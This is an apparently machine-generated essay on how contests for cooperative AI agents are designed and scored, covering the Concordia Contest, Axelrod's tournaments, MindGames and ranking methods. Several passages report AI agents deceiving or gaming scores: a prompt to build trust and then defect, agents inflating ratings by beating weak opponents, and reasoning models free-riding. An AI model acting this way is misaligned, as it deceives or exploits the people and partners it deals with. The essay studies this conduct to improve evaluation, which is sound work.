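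Testing the weak-model explanation takes some care, because the same small language model evidently ran the entries, the Game Master and the organisers' own characters. The contest used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and Smith and colleagues say that reproducing the experiments requires only calls to it. If a stronger model replaced it everywhere and the scores rose, the agents might be cooperating better, or the Game Master might be misreading them less often. Replacing the model only in the agents, and then only in the Game Master, would separate the two effects.

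Anyone with access to Gemma 2 could do most of this work, because the contest version of the library, 1.8.9, remains available and the organisers published the agents and scenarios. The tests would not address the other two limitations that Smith and colleagues mention. The 14 scenarios cover only a small part of social life, and all of them take place in text, so an agent that bargains well in them might still miss cues such as facial expressions.

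### Since the contest

Google DeepMind released Concordia 2.0 on 4 July 2025. The main change is that the Game Master is now the same kind of object as a player, and designers assemble both from interchangeable components. Simulations can also run in turns or with everyone acting at once, and users can save a simulation and restart it from that point. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0* (2025), two of the library's main architects say these changes are meant to make the library simpler and more flexible.

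Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish between users who want to evaluate AI systems, those who want to tell stories and those who want to model societies. They give the contest as an example of evaluation, which they think needs standard scenarios and clear measures of success. They also suggest that an evaluator can find out why an agent keeps failing at negotiation by replacing one part of the agent, such as its planning component, and running the task again.

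The new version would make some of the missing tests easier. A researcher could save an episode just before a worker decides whether to strike, then restart it with ten different agents in her place. All ten would face the same history, so differences in their behavior would depend less on chance events earlier in the episode. A researcher could also give the same conversation to several Game Masters and check whether they agree on what happened.

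Development has continued, and Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) lists version 2.4.0 in March 2026. Later users have mostly used the library for other purposes. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses it to simulate psychology laboratory experiments, again with Gemma 2 as the language model. A tool from the United Nations University (UNU) lets people run five of DeepMind's Concordia examples through a web page without writing code.

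It is unclear whether anyone has run the contest's scenarios with a 2026 model. A rerun would be cheap by the standards of current AI research, but the scenarios have been public since the contest. A newer model may have been trained on them, so a high score could partly reflect familiarity.

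## The resources organisers control

Every agent in the Concordia Contest ran on Gemma 2, so the scores reflect the organisers' choice of model as well as the entrants' work. The organisers also decided how much an agent could use the model, which partners it met and which program judged the outcome. A contest that made these choices differently might have a different winner.

### One model for every team

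Smith and colleagues write an entrant's agent as π ≡ LLM(f(o)). The scaffold f turns the observation o, which is the text the agent receives, into a prompt, and the language model, LLM, replies to it. In Haggling, for example, a scaffold might look up what a merchant has already promised, calculate her profit at the price on offer, and put both into the prompt. The model then writes what she says. An agent can repeat this process several times before it acts. Entrants submitted only f, and the organisers supplied the model.

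The organisers required every agent to run on the same model mainly for fairness, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. This also made scores easier to compare, because differences between entries could not come from differences between models, and it kept costs down, which let more people take part. The organisers considered several models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and chose Gemma 2 because it performed best for its price. The organisers of the AssetOpsBench challenge also fixed the model.

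Smith and colleagues add that the split lets organisers limit how much access to models determines the outcome, especially if more money or computing power becomes available. For example, organisers with a larger budget could pay to run every scaffold on a stronger model, and the teams would still compete on equal terms.

The organisers banned plug-ins, external databases and any interface they had not provided, because an agent that could contact outside services during the test could pass its questions to a stronger model.

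Because entrants could change only the code, the contest may have rewarded programming skill more than knowledge of language models. In the organisers' survey of 20 teams, those that rated themselves higher at programming tended to place better (a correlation of −0.81 with final rank, where 1 is the best rank). Teams that rated themselves higher at working with language models tended to place worse (0.48). These are self-ratings from a small group, so the exact figures are unreliable.

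### What a ranking on one model can show

Suppose scaffold A does most of the work in code. It keeps a list of promises, calculates payoffs, and lets the model choose between two options. Scaffold B gives the model the whole conversation and asks it to find a deal that suits everyone. The organisers run both scaffolds on a small model and a large one, with these invented average scores:

| | Small model | Large model |
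|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Scaffold B | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A wins by 0.10 on the small model and loses by 0.15 on the large one. This could happen because a small model loses track of long conversations and needs A's lists, while a large model can follow the conversation and would find better deals than the two options A allows.

A contest that uses only the small model produces the left column. These results show that A is the better scaffold for the small model, which is useful to anyone who plans to use that model. They do not show that A's design makes language model agents more cooperative in general, since B does better on the large model. They also do not show that agents can reach only 0.50, since the best combination reaches 0.75.

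Letting teams choose their own models would cause a different problem. If only B's team could afford the large model, A would score 0.50 and B 0.75, and nobody could tell how much of the 0.25 gap came from the scaffold. Starting from A on the small model, switching to B's scaffold lowers the score by 0.10, and then switching to the large model raises it by 0.35. If we switch the model first, the score rises by 0.10, and then B's scaffold raises it by another 0.15. Whether B's scaffold appears to help therefore depends on which change we make first.

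Some evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model comes from MindGames, a NeurIPS 2025 contest in which language model agents played strategy games against one another. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that built an agent on an 8-billion-parameter model for a hidden-role game. With a refined prompt, the agent won 25.0% of its games. Adding a layer that kept notes and made deductions about other players cut this to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on games played by a stronger one, the same design won 45.0%. Another team found that a memory module made an untrained 8-billion-parameter model play worse.

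Wang and colleagues conclude that such structure works best with a model trained to use it. But the first team's figures fill only three of the four cells in a table like the one above, leaving out the trained model without the extra layer. If that agent also won 45% of its games, the layer added nothing. The evidence that extra structure can hurt an untrained small model is stronger, and it may help explain why so few Concordia entries clearly beat the rational agent, since entrants could not train Gemma 2 to use their scaffolds.

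### Calls and tokens

Even when every team has the same model, one team could gain an advantage by using it more. An agent that drafts ten replies and picks the best needs at least ten times as many calls as one that writes a single reply. The Concordia organisers therefore capped the number of calls an agent could make at each step, a limit they compared to a weight category in sport. They also capped the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, that an agent could send and receive.

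The limits also let the organisers predict their costs. For example, an episode with five players, 20 steps and four calls per player per step takes 400 calls. With 14 scenarios, ten episodes of each and 25 entries, the final evaluation takes 1.4 million calls, not counting the Game Master's. Suppose one team's agent makes 40 calls per step instead. In a resident scenario where four of the five players are copies of that agent, an episode takes 3,280 calls, about eight times as many.

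A token limit affects how an agent cooperates as well as how much it costs to run. A long negotiation may not fit into the prompt, so the scaffold has to leave some of it out. A scaffold that keeps only the latest messages may drop a promise from the first day, while one that uses a call to summarise the agreement has fewer calls left for working out what its partners want. Some teams listed the limits on text length among their difficulties.

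Smith and colleagues do not give a number for either limit, although a reader would need both numbers to judge whether an agent failed to keep a promise because of its design or because the limits left it too little room. A limit on calls also restricts newer models less, because a reasoning model can work through a problem at length within a single call. Organisers who want to limit how much such a model reasons would have to count its reasoning tokens.

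### Credits and prizes

Requiring every team to use the same model made the final test more equal, but teams with more computing power could still run more trials while developing their agents and make better decisions about what to change.

Suppose the scores of single episodes have a standard deviation of 0.25, and a team wants to know whether a new prompt raises the average by 0.05. With 20 episodes per prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, which is larger than the improvement. With 200, it falls to 0.025. A team that can run only the smaller trial will often keep the worse prompt by chance.

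The Cooperative AI Foundation announced $50,000 in computing credits, but reported in its retrospective that contestants received $33,000 in computing support, thanks to Google DeepMind's co-sponsorship. Divided equally among the 25 teams that entered the final, that would be $1,320 per team, but the Foundation did not publish how it allocated the support.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 teams said that limited computing resources had held them back and six said their resources were adequate, so the shortfall does not show that teams had enough. The survey covered only teams that had submitted a final agent, so it missed any that gave up because they could not afford to continue. The application deadline of 5 October may have been part of the problem. It fell less than three weeks into the development phase and two weeks before the developers added State Formation to the library, so applicants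 had to estimate their needs before they had seen every substrate. A second round of applications or a small allowance for every active team would have helped.

The prize fund was much smaller than the credits on offer, and the organisers used it partly to encourage openness. They could withhold a prize from a team that did not publish its code, and all finalists had to show them their code in private. Teams still had a competitive reason for secrecy, and a few disguised their agents' names so that rivals could not guess how the agents worked.

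### Partners and referees

The background agents are a resource too, and in visitor mode they make up most of the players. Their quality depends partly on the model that runs them. Suppose a worker in Labor Collective Action is meant to strike whenever two others do, but the small model running it often miscounts. A focal agent that persuades two colleagues to strike may then score lower, even though it did what the scenario was designed to reward. A stronger model could make the worker more reliable and the scenario a better test.

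Anyone who repeats the contest with a newer model has to decide whether to update the background agents as well. Keeping them on Gemma 2 makes the new scores easier to compare with the old ones, but those scores then partly measure how well an agent copes with clumsy partners. Updating them may make the partners behave as intended, but it changes the test.

Scores also depend on the Game Master and the reward model. Because a language model interprets what players write, an entrant may gain by writing in a style that the model reads correctly. A scaffold that ends every turn with a plain statement such as "Maeve sells ten apples to Linnea for twelve coins" is less likely to be misread than one that produces a charming but vague speech. This is not entirely a flaw, because clear communication is part of cooperating, but a contest should reward clarity towards the partner as well as towards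 the model.

In MindGames, the referee was ordinary code that accepted moves only in set formats. Code applies rules consistently, but in some of the games a badly formatted or illegal move could end play immediately. The results therefore depended partly on how reliably an agent followed formatting instructions, which is weak evidence of how it treats others.

### Do stronger models cooperate more?

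Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that stronger models do not always cooperate better, so a contest on a small model does not necessarily understate what current agents can do.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in social dilemmas, including models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families. They found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, also cites Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated games where players contribute to a shared good.

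Reasoning may not be the whole explanation. Tewolde's project, CoopEval, ran six language models through the same set of games. In single-round social dilemmas, the recent models consistently defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes cooperated.

CoopEval kept the models and games the same and changed the rules under which the models interacted. Its scores run from 0, when all the models defect, to 1, the cooperative outcome.

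| Rule added to the games | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| New partners see a player's record and the records of its past partners | 0.227 |
| New partners see a player's own recent record | 0.321 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.587 |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.695 |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 0.801 |

Tewolde and his co-authors proved that all these rules can, in theory, sustain cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), each rule makes that outcome stable as well. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used the rules. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than a partner's history, but cautions that he tested only one or two versions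 of each rule.

A model's behaviour in a one-round dilemma is a poor guide to its score in a contest. A model that reasons well and pursues only its own payoff will defect in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of Concordia's scenarios, however, were meant to reward cooperation. A stronger model may score higher in the scenarios that do so because it recognises that cooperating benefits it, but it may also find any loopholes the scenarios contain. A model's ability and its inclination to cooperate can therefore push its score in opposite directions, and a contest run on a single model cannot separate their effects.

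Letting entrants choose their model can also select for or against cooperation. Tewolde simulated a population in which strategies that earn more become more common. Without any added rule, GPT-4o died out and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repeated meetings, mediation or contracts, the score rose to 0.99 or more. Entrants would probably apply similar pressure by picking whichever model earned the most. A free choice should therefore favour cooperative models if the scenarios reward cooperation, and models that exploit others if they do not.

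### Divisions by model size

MindGames used both approaches. Its Efficient division allowed only models with publicly available weights and at most about 9 billion parameters. Its Unlimited division allowed any model, including commercial ones.

The two divisions encouraged different kinds of work. Four of the top six entries in the Efficient division had trained their models on game records, while five of the top six in the Unlimited division had done no training for the games and relied on stronger models with prompts or other scaffolding. But In2AI, a team that included some Concordia Contest entrants, won the track combining three games in both divisions. It used the same trained version of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, each time. In the Unlimited division, In2AI finished ahead of agents running on GPT-5.

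In2AI won narrowly, with an average rating of 38.0 against 37.1 for the best GPT-5 agent, which had higher ratings in two of the three games. In2AI won because of its large lead in the third, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma (39.5 to 34.9). Only the player with the highest total won that game, so a high rating did not require cooperation. The runner-up's prompts included a plan to build trust and then defect.

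Ratings from the two divisions are not directly comparable, because agents in each division played different opponents. In2AI's own model received 34.2 in the Efficient division and 38.0 in the Unlimited one. Wang and colleagues advise against treating such differences as a strict comparison. To measure the effect of size, organisers would have to test entries from both divisions with the same partners.

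A limit on model size also does not limit spending. In2AI trained its small model against much larger ones, first an open model with 120 billion parameters and then commercial models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used the expensive opponents only occasionally, but a team without a budget could not have done the same. The LLM Efficiency Challenge, a contest outside cooperation research, restricted training directly. Entrants had to start from an approved model, use only open-source data, and finish training within 24 hours on a single graphics card, with separate tracks for two types of card. Rules like these put entrants on a more equal footing than a size limit alone, although organisers would need some way to check that entrants had followed them.

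### Should the model be fixed?

A fixed model gives a clean comparison, but the results go out of date quickly. Gemma 2 came out in mid-2024, and the full report on the contest appeared about a year and a half later. By then, the average score showed little about how well current systems cooperated. The ranking is still useful for a narrower purpose, which is to show how much a team can gain by writing better code around a weak model. This also applies to people who use small models because they are cheap or can run on their own computers.

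Letting entrants choose their model gives a more current picture, but the result may depend on which teams can pay and on how a company trained its model. In2AI's success weakens the claim that the most expensive model always wins, but money remains a concern because the team used expensive models in training. A fixed model that entrants cannot train rules out that kind of spending.

Divisions by model size are a reasonable compromise. Organisers can keep the size limit and let entrants use the best small model of the year, which keeps costs down without tying the contest to an old model. Teams become harder to compare, since two teams in the same division may use different models. Organisers could correct for this by also running a few standard scaffolds on every model that entrants choose.

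Organisers can also run old entries on new models. The main difficulty with doing this for Concordia is that teams wrote their scaffolds for Gemma 2. A prompt that repeats the same instruction four times may help a model that tends to lose track of instructions but hinder a better one, so a falling score would not prove that the underlying idea was bad. Organisers could give the original teams a week to adapt their prompts, then publish the scores from before and after the changes.

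*MINDGAMES* tests new agents against old ones. Its organisers selected strong, reliable entries from the Efficient division as opponents. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and only its own rating changes. Researchers can keep using these opponents because they run on models with public weights, whereas an agent built on a commercial model may stop working when the company withdraws the model.

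A better option for the next contest would be to keep one model hidden, as with the scenarios. Teams would develop their scaffolds on a known small model, and the organisers would run the finalists on a second model that no team could practise with. A scaffold that did well on both would be better evidence of a general method for cooperation. If the second model cost ten times as much per call, testing five finalists on it would cost twice as much as the original evaluation of 25 entries.

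## Tournaments in which entrants test one another

When organisers write the background population, they decide which partners an agent will meet. In cross-play, the submitted agents are each other's partners instead. An agent's score then depends on the other entries, so the winner could change if those were different.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs to play it. Each match lasted 200 moves. On each move, the two programs earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned none. Meetings in Melting Pot's version of the game are scored the same way. Each of the 14 entries played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked the entries by total points.

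The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. It can never outscore a partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won because it earned 600 points, the reward for unbroken cooperation, or nearly that with ten of its 15 partners.

Axelrod then published an analysis of the results and held a second tournament open to the public, including readers of computer hobby magazines. This time 63 programs competed, and he did not tell entrants how long the matches would be. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, many of the new programs would have done much better than Tit for Tat in the first tournament. But they had to play one another instead of the earlier entries, and Tit for Tat won again.

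A single entrant can change the result of such a tournament. Suppose only three programs enter: Tit for Tat, one that always defects and one that always cooperates. In matches of 200 moves, the defector takes 1,000 points from the cooperator, 204 from Tit for Tat and 200 from its own copy, a total of 1,404. Tit for Tat earns 600 from the cooperator, 600 from its copy and 199 from the defector, a total of 1,399, and loses by five points. If a second team also submits Tit for Tat, each of the two Tit for Tat entries earns 1,999 and the defector earns 1,608.

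### How far the winner depended on the field

Something similar happened in the first tournament. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the points that each program earned against every other. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) Axelrod called the top eight programs "nice" because they were not the first to defect. They earned almost the same against one another, so their ranking depended mostly on how they scored against two less friendly programs, by Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called kingmakers.

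The table shows how much one kingmaker mattered. Tit for Tat earned 597 points against Graaskamp's program, while the runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, earned 310. Without that opponent, the runner-up would have finished ahead of Tit for Tat, with 7,197 points to 6,971.

Rapoport and colleagues instead divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final, repeating this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program (42.1% of the time) but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and the program that originally came sixth won 24.8%.

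The table also suggests why. When Tideman and Chieruzzi's program met Tit for Tat, it earned 600 and Tit for Tat 595. Those are the scores we would expect if their program cooperated for 198 moves and then defected twice (594 + 5 + 1 against 594 + 0 + 1). The sixth-placed program's scores show the same pattern. Both programs could do this because their designers knew how long a match would last. In the second tournament, Axelrod prevented this by hiding the length.

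Rapoport and colleagues found that Tit for Tat tied for last place in a tournament between the eight nice programs alone, but the totals differed by only five points in about 4,790. Programs that all cooperate with one another are hard to rank, and any difference between them comes from small tricks like the one at the end of the match. A tournament must include some difficult partners to show which cooperators are good at dealing with them.

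Ranking programs by matches won instead of total points also puts Tit for Tat last, with no wins. The two rankings are almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.10). Rapoport and colleagues consider total points an odd choice, pointing out that most sports count wins, but total points suit a test of cooperation better. They keep each match a mixed-motive game, in which a program can do well without beating anyone, whereas counting wins makes one side's gain the other's loss.

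More of the original code survives for the second tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the 63 programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repetitions and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so a different program could easily have won Axelrod's tournament by chance. Borufsen's program behaves much like Tit for Tat, but it is designed to break cycles of retaliation and it stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile. The original runner-up dropped to 12th. Knight and colleagues found and fixed a bug in its code, but they do not know whether the bug affected Axelrod's results.

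They then tested how the winner would change if more programs had entered, using 209 strategies from a public library.

| Field | What happened to Tit for Tat and the other original entries |
|---|---|
| One extra entrant | Tit for Tat won 85% of the possible tournaments |
| Two extra entrants | 72% |
| Three extra entrants | 61% |
| Four extra entrants | 75% |
| No extra entrants, but 1% of moves flipped by accident | Tit for Tat lost its lead, and Borufsen's program, in 10th place, ranked above it |
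| All 209 extra entrants | Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, in 16th place |

Adding a few new entrants therefore seldom dislodged Tit for Tat, but adding a few hundred did. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly reports that Tit for Tat won none of 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies.

Knight and colleagues suggest that the original field was stable because entrants to the second tournament knew that Tit for Tat had won, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, programs cooperated on 75% of moves. Most winners of the largest tournament were programs that researchers had trained by machine learning. They cooperated with one another but not with low-ranked opponents, which they apparently exploited. A tournament with many weak entries rewards such exploitation,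 just as the Melting Pot Contest rewarded teams that exploited the organisers' bots.

Tit for Tat's two victories are therefore good evidence that a simple, reciprocating strategy does well among mostly cooperative strategies, but weaker evidence about tournaments with more exploiters or accidents.

### Contests running today

Three current contests use entrants as partners for AI agents. The oldest is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which reached its 17th edition in 2026. *The 17th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Baarslag, 2026) announced three leagues, with a submission deadline at the end of May and a final session at a conference in Bremen in August. In one league, agents bargain with one another, and their main purpose, according to the call, is to "negotiate and deceive". In another, each agent negotiates for a factory manager in a simulated supply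 chain. In the third, agents negotiate with people. The organisers offered more than 5,000 euros in travel scholarships and plan to keep the submitted agents as a collection for other researchers.

*GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* announced a contest in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, with play scheduled for 1 to 29 August 2026 and US$6,000 in prizes. GLEE stands for Games in Language-based Economic Environments. Teams run their agents live against other agents and people, and people can also compete through a web page. Human opponents make the test more realistic, but if an agent does badly because it met several unusually stubborn people, organisers cannot repeat the match with a different agent.

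The MindGames contest of 2025 has published the most detailed results. According to *MINDGAMES*, 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. There were four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops between battlefields.
- A three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, with a chance to talk before each decision.
- Codenames, in which two teams compete to guess words from one-word clues.
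- Secret Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to eliminate the other players.

From July to October, anyone could enter agents on an open ladder, where a program matched them continuously. In the final stage, the organisers froze the qualifying teams' submissions, reset the ratings and required each agent to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia or 30 of each of the other games.

The rating system, TrueSkill, estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Every agent starts at 25, with a standard deviation of about 8.3, and surprising results move its estimate further. Besides its two divisions by model size, the contest had one track for Secret Mafia and another for the other three games.

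| Track and division | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three games, small models | In2AI, 34.2 | STARS, 26.8 | RLGaming, 25.8 |
| Three games, any model | In2AI, 38.0 | RLGaming, 37.1 | Odyssean, 34.2 |
| Secret Mafia, small models | RLGaming, 27.2 | Tungsten, 23.8 | Odyssean, 18.4 |
| Secret Mafia, any model | Phoebus, 13.9 | CerebrAI, 7.8 | RLGaming, 3.2 |

These ratings depend heavily on the pool of entrants. In Secret Mafia, Phoebus won 82.7% of its games in the open division and had a rating of 13.9, while RLGaming won 73.1% in the small-model division and had a rating of 27.2.

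The organisers also found that some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak opponents. These were simple agents that the organisers had kept online throughout the first stage so that entrants would always have somebody to play. For the final stage, the organisers fixed the ratings of their own agents and mostly matched entrants with one another. But the pool was then rather small, and they estimate that more than 15 active agents per track would have given steadier ratings. In the small-model division, the final ranking for each of the three games has only five agents.

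Mistakes by other entrants caused a further problem. In Secret Mafia, an agent could lose its place in the game by twice naming an invalid target. RLGaming's winning agent made errors in four of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly shows which agents could survive games in which others failed. They suggest interpreting any ranking this way if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the games that end early do so before half their normal length. Other entrants may therefore be unrealistic partners too, and it takes detailed logs to notice this.

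The Prisoner's Dilemma results were cleaner, but the scoring favoured defection. A match lasts five rounds, and each of the three players plays both of the others every round. If all three always cooperate, they earn 30 points each and share first place. If one defects against both partners in the last round, it earns 34 points to their 27 and wins alone. Because the organisers rated agents on winning, an agent such as Tit for Tat, which never outscores its partner, could at best share first place in a two-player match. A third player gives it some chance of winning, but agents still have an incentive to finish ahead of their partners.

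### Elo and its alternatives

Tournament organisers need a way to turn many separate results into one ranking. Smith and colleagues mainly used the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each agent has a rating, R, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one agent will beat the other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

E is A's expected share of wins, with a draw counting as half a win. On Concordia's hidden scenarios, the top agent had a rating of 1588 and the second 1577. The difference of 11 gives the leader an expected share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0275)), or about 52%, against the second agent. The rational agent, the organisers' baseline, had a rating of 1477, which gives the leader an expected share of about 65% against it.

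After each result, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. Suppose at most 20 points can change hands and the leader's expected score against the baseline is 0.65. The leader gains 20 × (1 − 0.65) = 7 points if it wins and drops 13 if it loses. Because points only move between agents, the average rating stays the same, and it was 1500 in both stages of the Concordia Contest. A rating therefore shows only how an agent compares with the others in its pool. An agent that keeps playing equally well can still lose points if the weaker agents leave.

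A single number per agent also cannot describe a cycle. Suppose agents A, B and C play the same 14 scenarios, and we compare each pair by counting the scenarios in which each agent scores higher. A beats B by 10 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 5, and C beats A by 8 to 6. Elo would rank A first, with B and C tied, even though C usually beats A.

To reduce this problem, Smith and colleagues also used three voting rules, which treat each scenario's ranking of the agents by score as a ballot.

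*Copeland's method* counts how many rivals an agent beats in a majority of scenarios, with a tie counting as half. *Ranked Pairs* starts with the largest majority and works down, accepting each result unless it contradicts those already accepted. *Iterative Maximal Lotteries* finds a lottery over the agents in which no rival would be expected to win a majority against the agent drawn. If one agent beats all the others, it gets the whole lottery. If the top agents beat one another in a cycle, they share it. The method ranks the agents in the lottery at the top, removes them and repeats the calculation for the rest.

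The rules can disagree even with only three agents:

| Method | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Elo | A first, B and C level |
| Copeland | All three level |
| Ranked Pairs | A, then B, then C (it ignores C's narrow win over A) |
| Iterative Maximal Lotteries | C gets 1/2 of the lottery, A gets 1/3 and B gets 1/6 |

Each of these results is correct under its own method, and the methods differ in how much weight they give a large majority and how they handle a cycle.

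### The Concordia final

In the Concordia Contest, all entries first played the hidden scenarios with partners chosen by the organisers, and the best entries then played with one another for the final ranking. The report refers to both five and six finalists, probably because its final tables list five submitted agents and the rational agent.

In the first stage, the entries played with the organisers' background players, not one another. An Elo "win" there presumably means one agent scored higher than another in the same scenario. Smith and colleagues also tried *Evaluation without Aggregation*, an experimental method that holds a separate vote for every run instead of averaging the runs first. The table gives the finalists' Elo ratings in both stages and their first-stage places among the 26 agents, including the baseline.

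| Agent | Elo, first stage | Place by Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without Aggregation | Elo, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1476 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 1459 |
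| MegaMind | 1588 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1433 |

MegaMind, the leader on the hidden scenarios, came last in the final, below the baseline. The winner was taehun_cgcal, which had been in fourth place. Its rank in the first stage ranges from 2nd to 13th depending on the ranking method. If the organisers had used Ranked Pairs or Evaluation without Aggregation to choose five finalists, taehun_cgcal would not have been among them. Copeland's method would have excluded super_agent from the final, and the lotteries would have excluded loss_aversion_agent.

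The Elo ranking gave little reason to draw the line after fifth place. The fifth-place agent had 1562 points and the sixth-place agent had 1558, a difference that predicts the higher-ranked agent would win 50.6% of comparisons between them. The organisers would have needed about 30,000 independent comparisons to distinguish this from an even match with any confidence, and they had 14 scenarios.

There are also signs of a cycle near the top. The lottery method gave scores of 17.43 to super_agent, 17.31 to xaurish_v2v_agent and 17.25 to taehun_cgcal. The fractional parts add up to about 1, as they would if the three shared one lottery because each had beaten one of the other two and lost to the other. In that case, no ranking of the three would match all of their head-to-head results.

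One of the first-stage tables also looks unreliable. MegaMind's Copeland score of 25 means it beat all 25 other agents. An agent that beats every rival must rank first alone under Ranked Pairs, but the report gives MegaMind and super_agent 23 each. The two calculations probably used different data or an unusual version of Ranked Pairs, so the winner's eighth place under that method deserves less weight than the other results.

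In the final, all four methods put taehun_cgcal first, fluffyagent second and loss_aversion_agent third. The three voting rules put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last, while Elo puts MegaMind last. The same results can produce both rankings. Suppose MegaMind wins 52% of comparisons against super_agent and the baseline but only 25% against each of the top three, for an average of 35.8%. Suppose also that the baseline wins 48% against MegaMind, 45% against super_agent and 40% against each of the top three, for an average of 42.6%. MegaMind then ranks above the baseline if majorities are counted, but below it if all comparisons are counted.

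Smith and colleagues take the agreement on the top three as a sign that these agents cooperate robustly. But all four methods count the same games, so their agreement shows that the order does not depend much on the counting rule. The order might still be different with other finalists. The organisers' combined Elo rating for both stages also gives the same top three (1546, 1526 and 1524), but this is not independent confirmation because the rating includes the results of the final.

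One final with six agents is too little evidence to explain why MegaMind fell so far. MegaMind was designed to choose from several "expert" personalities the one best suited to counter its opponents, whereas taehun_cgcal was designed to look for common ground between the other agents while taking account of its own expected profit. The result could mean that countering opponents works on the organisers' bots and that looking for common ground works with capable rivals. But MegaMind may also have suited those bots by luck, or it may have been unusually bad with one or two finalists that another year's contest would not have included.

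Something similar happened to Tit for Tat in the two-stage tournaments that Rapoport and colleagues simulated. It reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of its finals, because the difficult partners that had helped it stand out were gone. Selecting finalists leaves only entrants that did well in the earlier stage. Concordia's finalists had all done well with the organisers' bots, so the final could not show how any of them would treat a weak or hostile entrant.

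### Chosen partners or whoever turns up

If an agent does well with the organisers' partners, we know that it can handle the kinds of behaviour the organisers thought to include. The organisers can run the same partners again, test one kind of behaviour at a time, compare this year's agents with last year's, and check that each partner offers an opportunity to cooperate. But the test leaves out any behaviour they didn't think of, and a team may learn the partners' habits from the public scenarios.

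Doing well against other entrants shows that an agent copes with the agents this group of competitors built. Rivals may think of strategies that no organiser would, and they have a reason to find an agent's weaknesses, which makes the test harder to prepare for. The results are also harder to interpret, since nobody ensures that the partners are competent or willing to cooperate. If all the teams copy last year's winner, an agent may rank highly simply because it behaves like the others.

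A combination is better than either alone, but the two scores measure different things, so organisers should publish both rather than let the final replace the first stage. They could also recalculate the final after removing each finalist in turn, as we did with Graaskamp's program, and should tell readers if this changes the winner. Recalculating needs no extra games if the finalists met in pairs, but games with several different entrants at once would have to be played again.

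Organisers can also choose partners for one year's contest from the previous year's entrants. The negotiating competition keeps its agents for this purpose, and MindGames uses a fixed set of strong entries, three for its general track and four for Secret Mafia. Even a small set can be informative. Axelrod found that a program's results against just five of the others predicted 97.9% of the variation in overall scores, and Knight and colleagues got 95.7% in their reproduction. However, those five were representative only of the 1980 field, and Axelrod could identify them only after everybody had played. Publishing the set also lets teams practise against it, so results against it gradually become less informative about how agents treat strangers.

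## Ability profiles and tests of single abilities

MegaMind led the Concordia Contest on the hidden scenarios but then did badly against the other finalists. It may have been poor at persuading capable rivals, or slow to notice when a partner was exploiting it. Each weakness would need a different fix, but a single total score does not distinguish them. Two agents with the same total may also have opposite strengths.

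Some researchers have responded to this problem by re-analysing contest scores to estimate each agent's separate abilities. Others propose testing the abilities one at a time, mostly outside contests.

### Labelling what a scenario demands

To infer abilities from contest scores, organisers first label what each scenario requires. Each label is either present or absent. The organisers of the 2024 contest wrote eight labels before it began, which Smith and colleagues define as follows.

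| Label | What the agent has to do | Substrates |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Get the best outcome for itself by communicating | Haggling, State Formation |
| Persuasion | Convince others with good arguments, while keeping a cooperative intent | All except Haggling |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Recognise and sanction uncooperative acts | Reality Show, Labor Collective Action |
| Calculation | Reason about payoffs in numbers | Reality Show, Haggling, Labor Collective Action |
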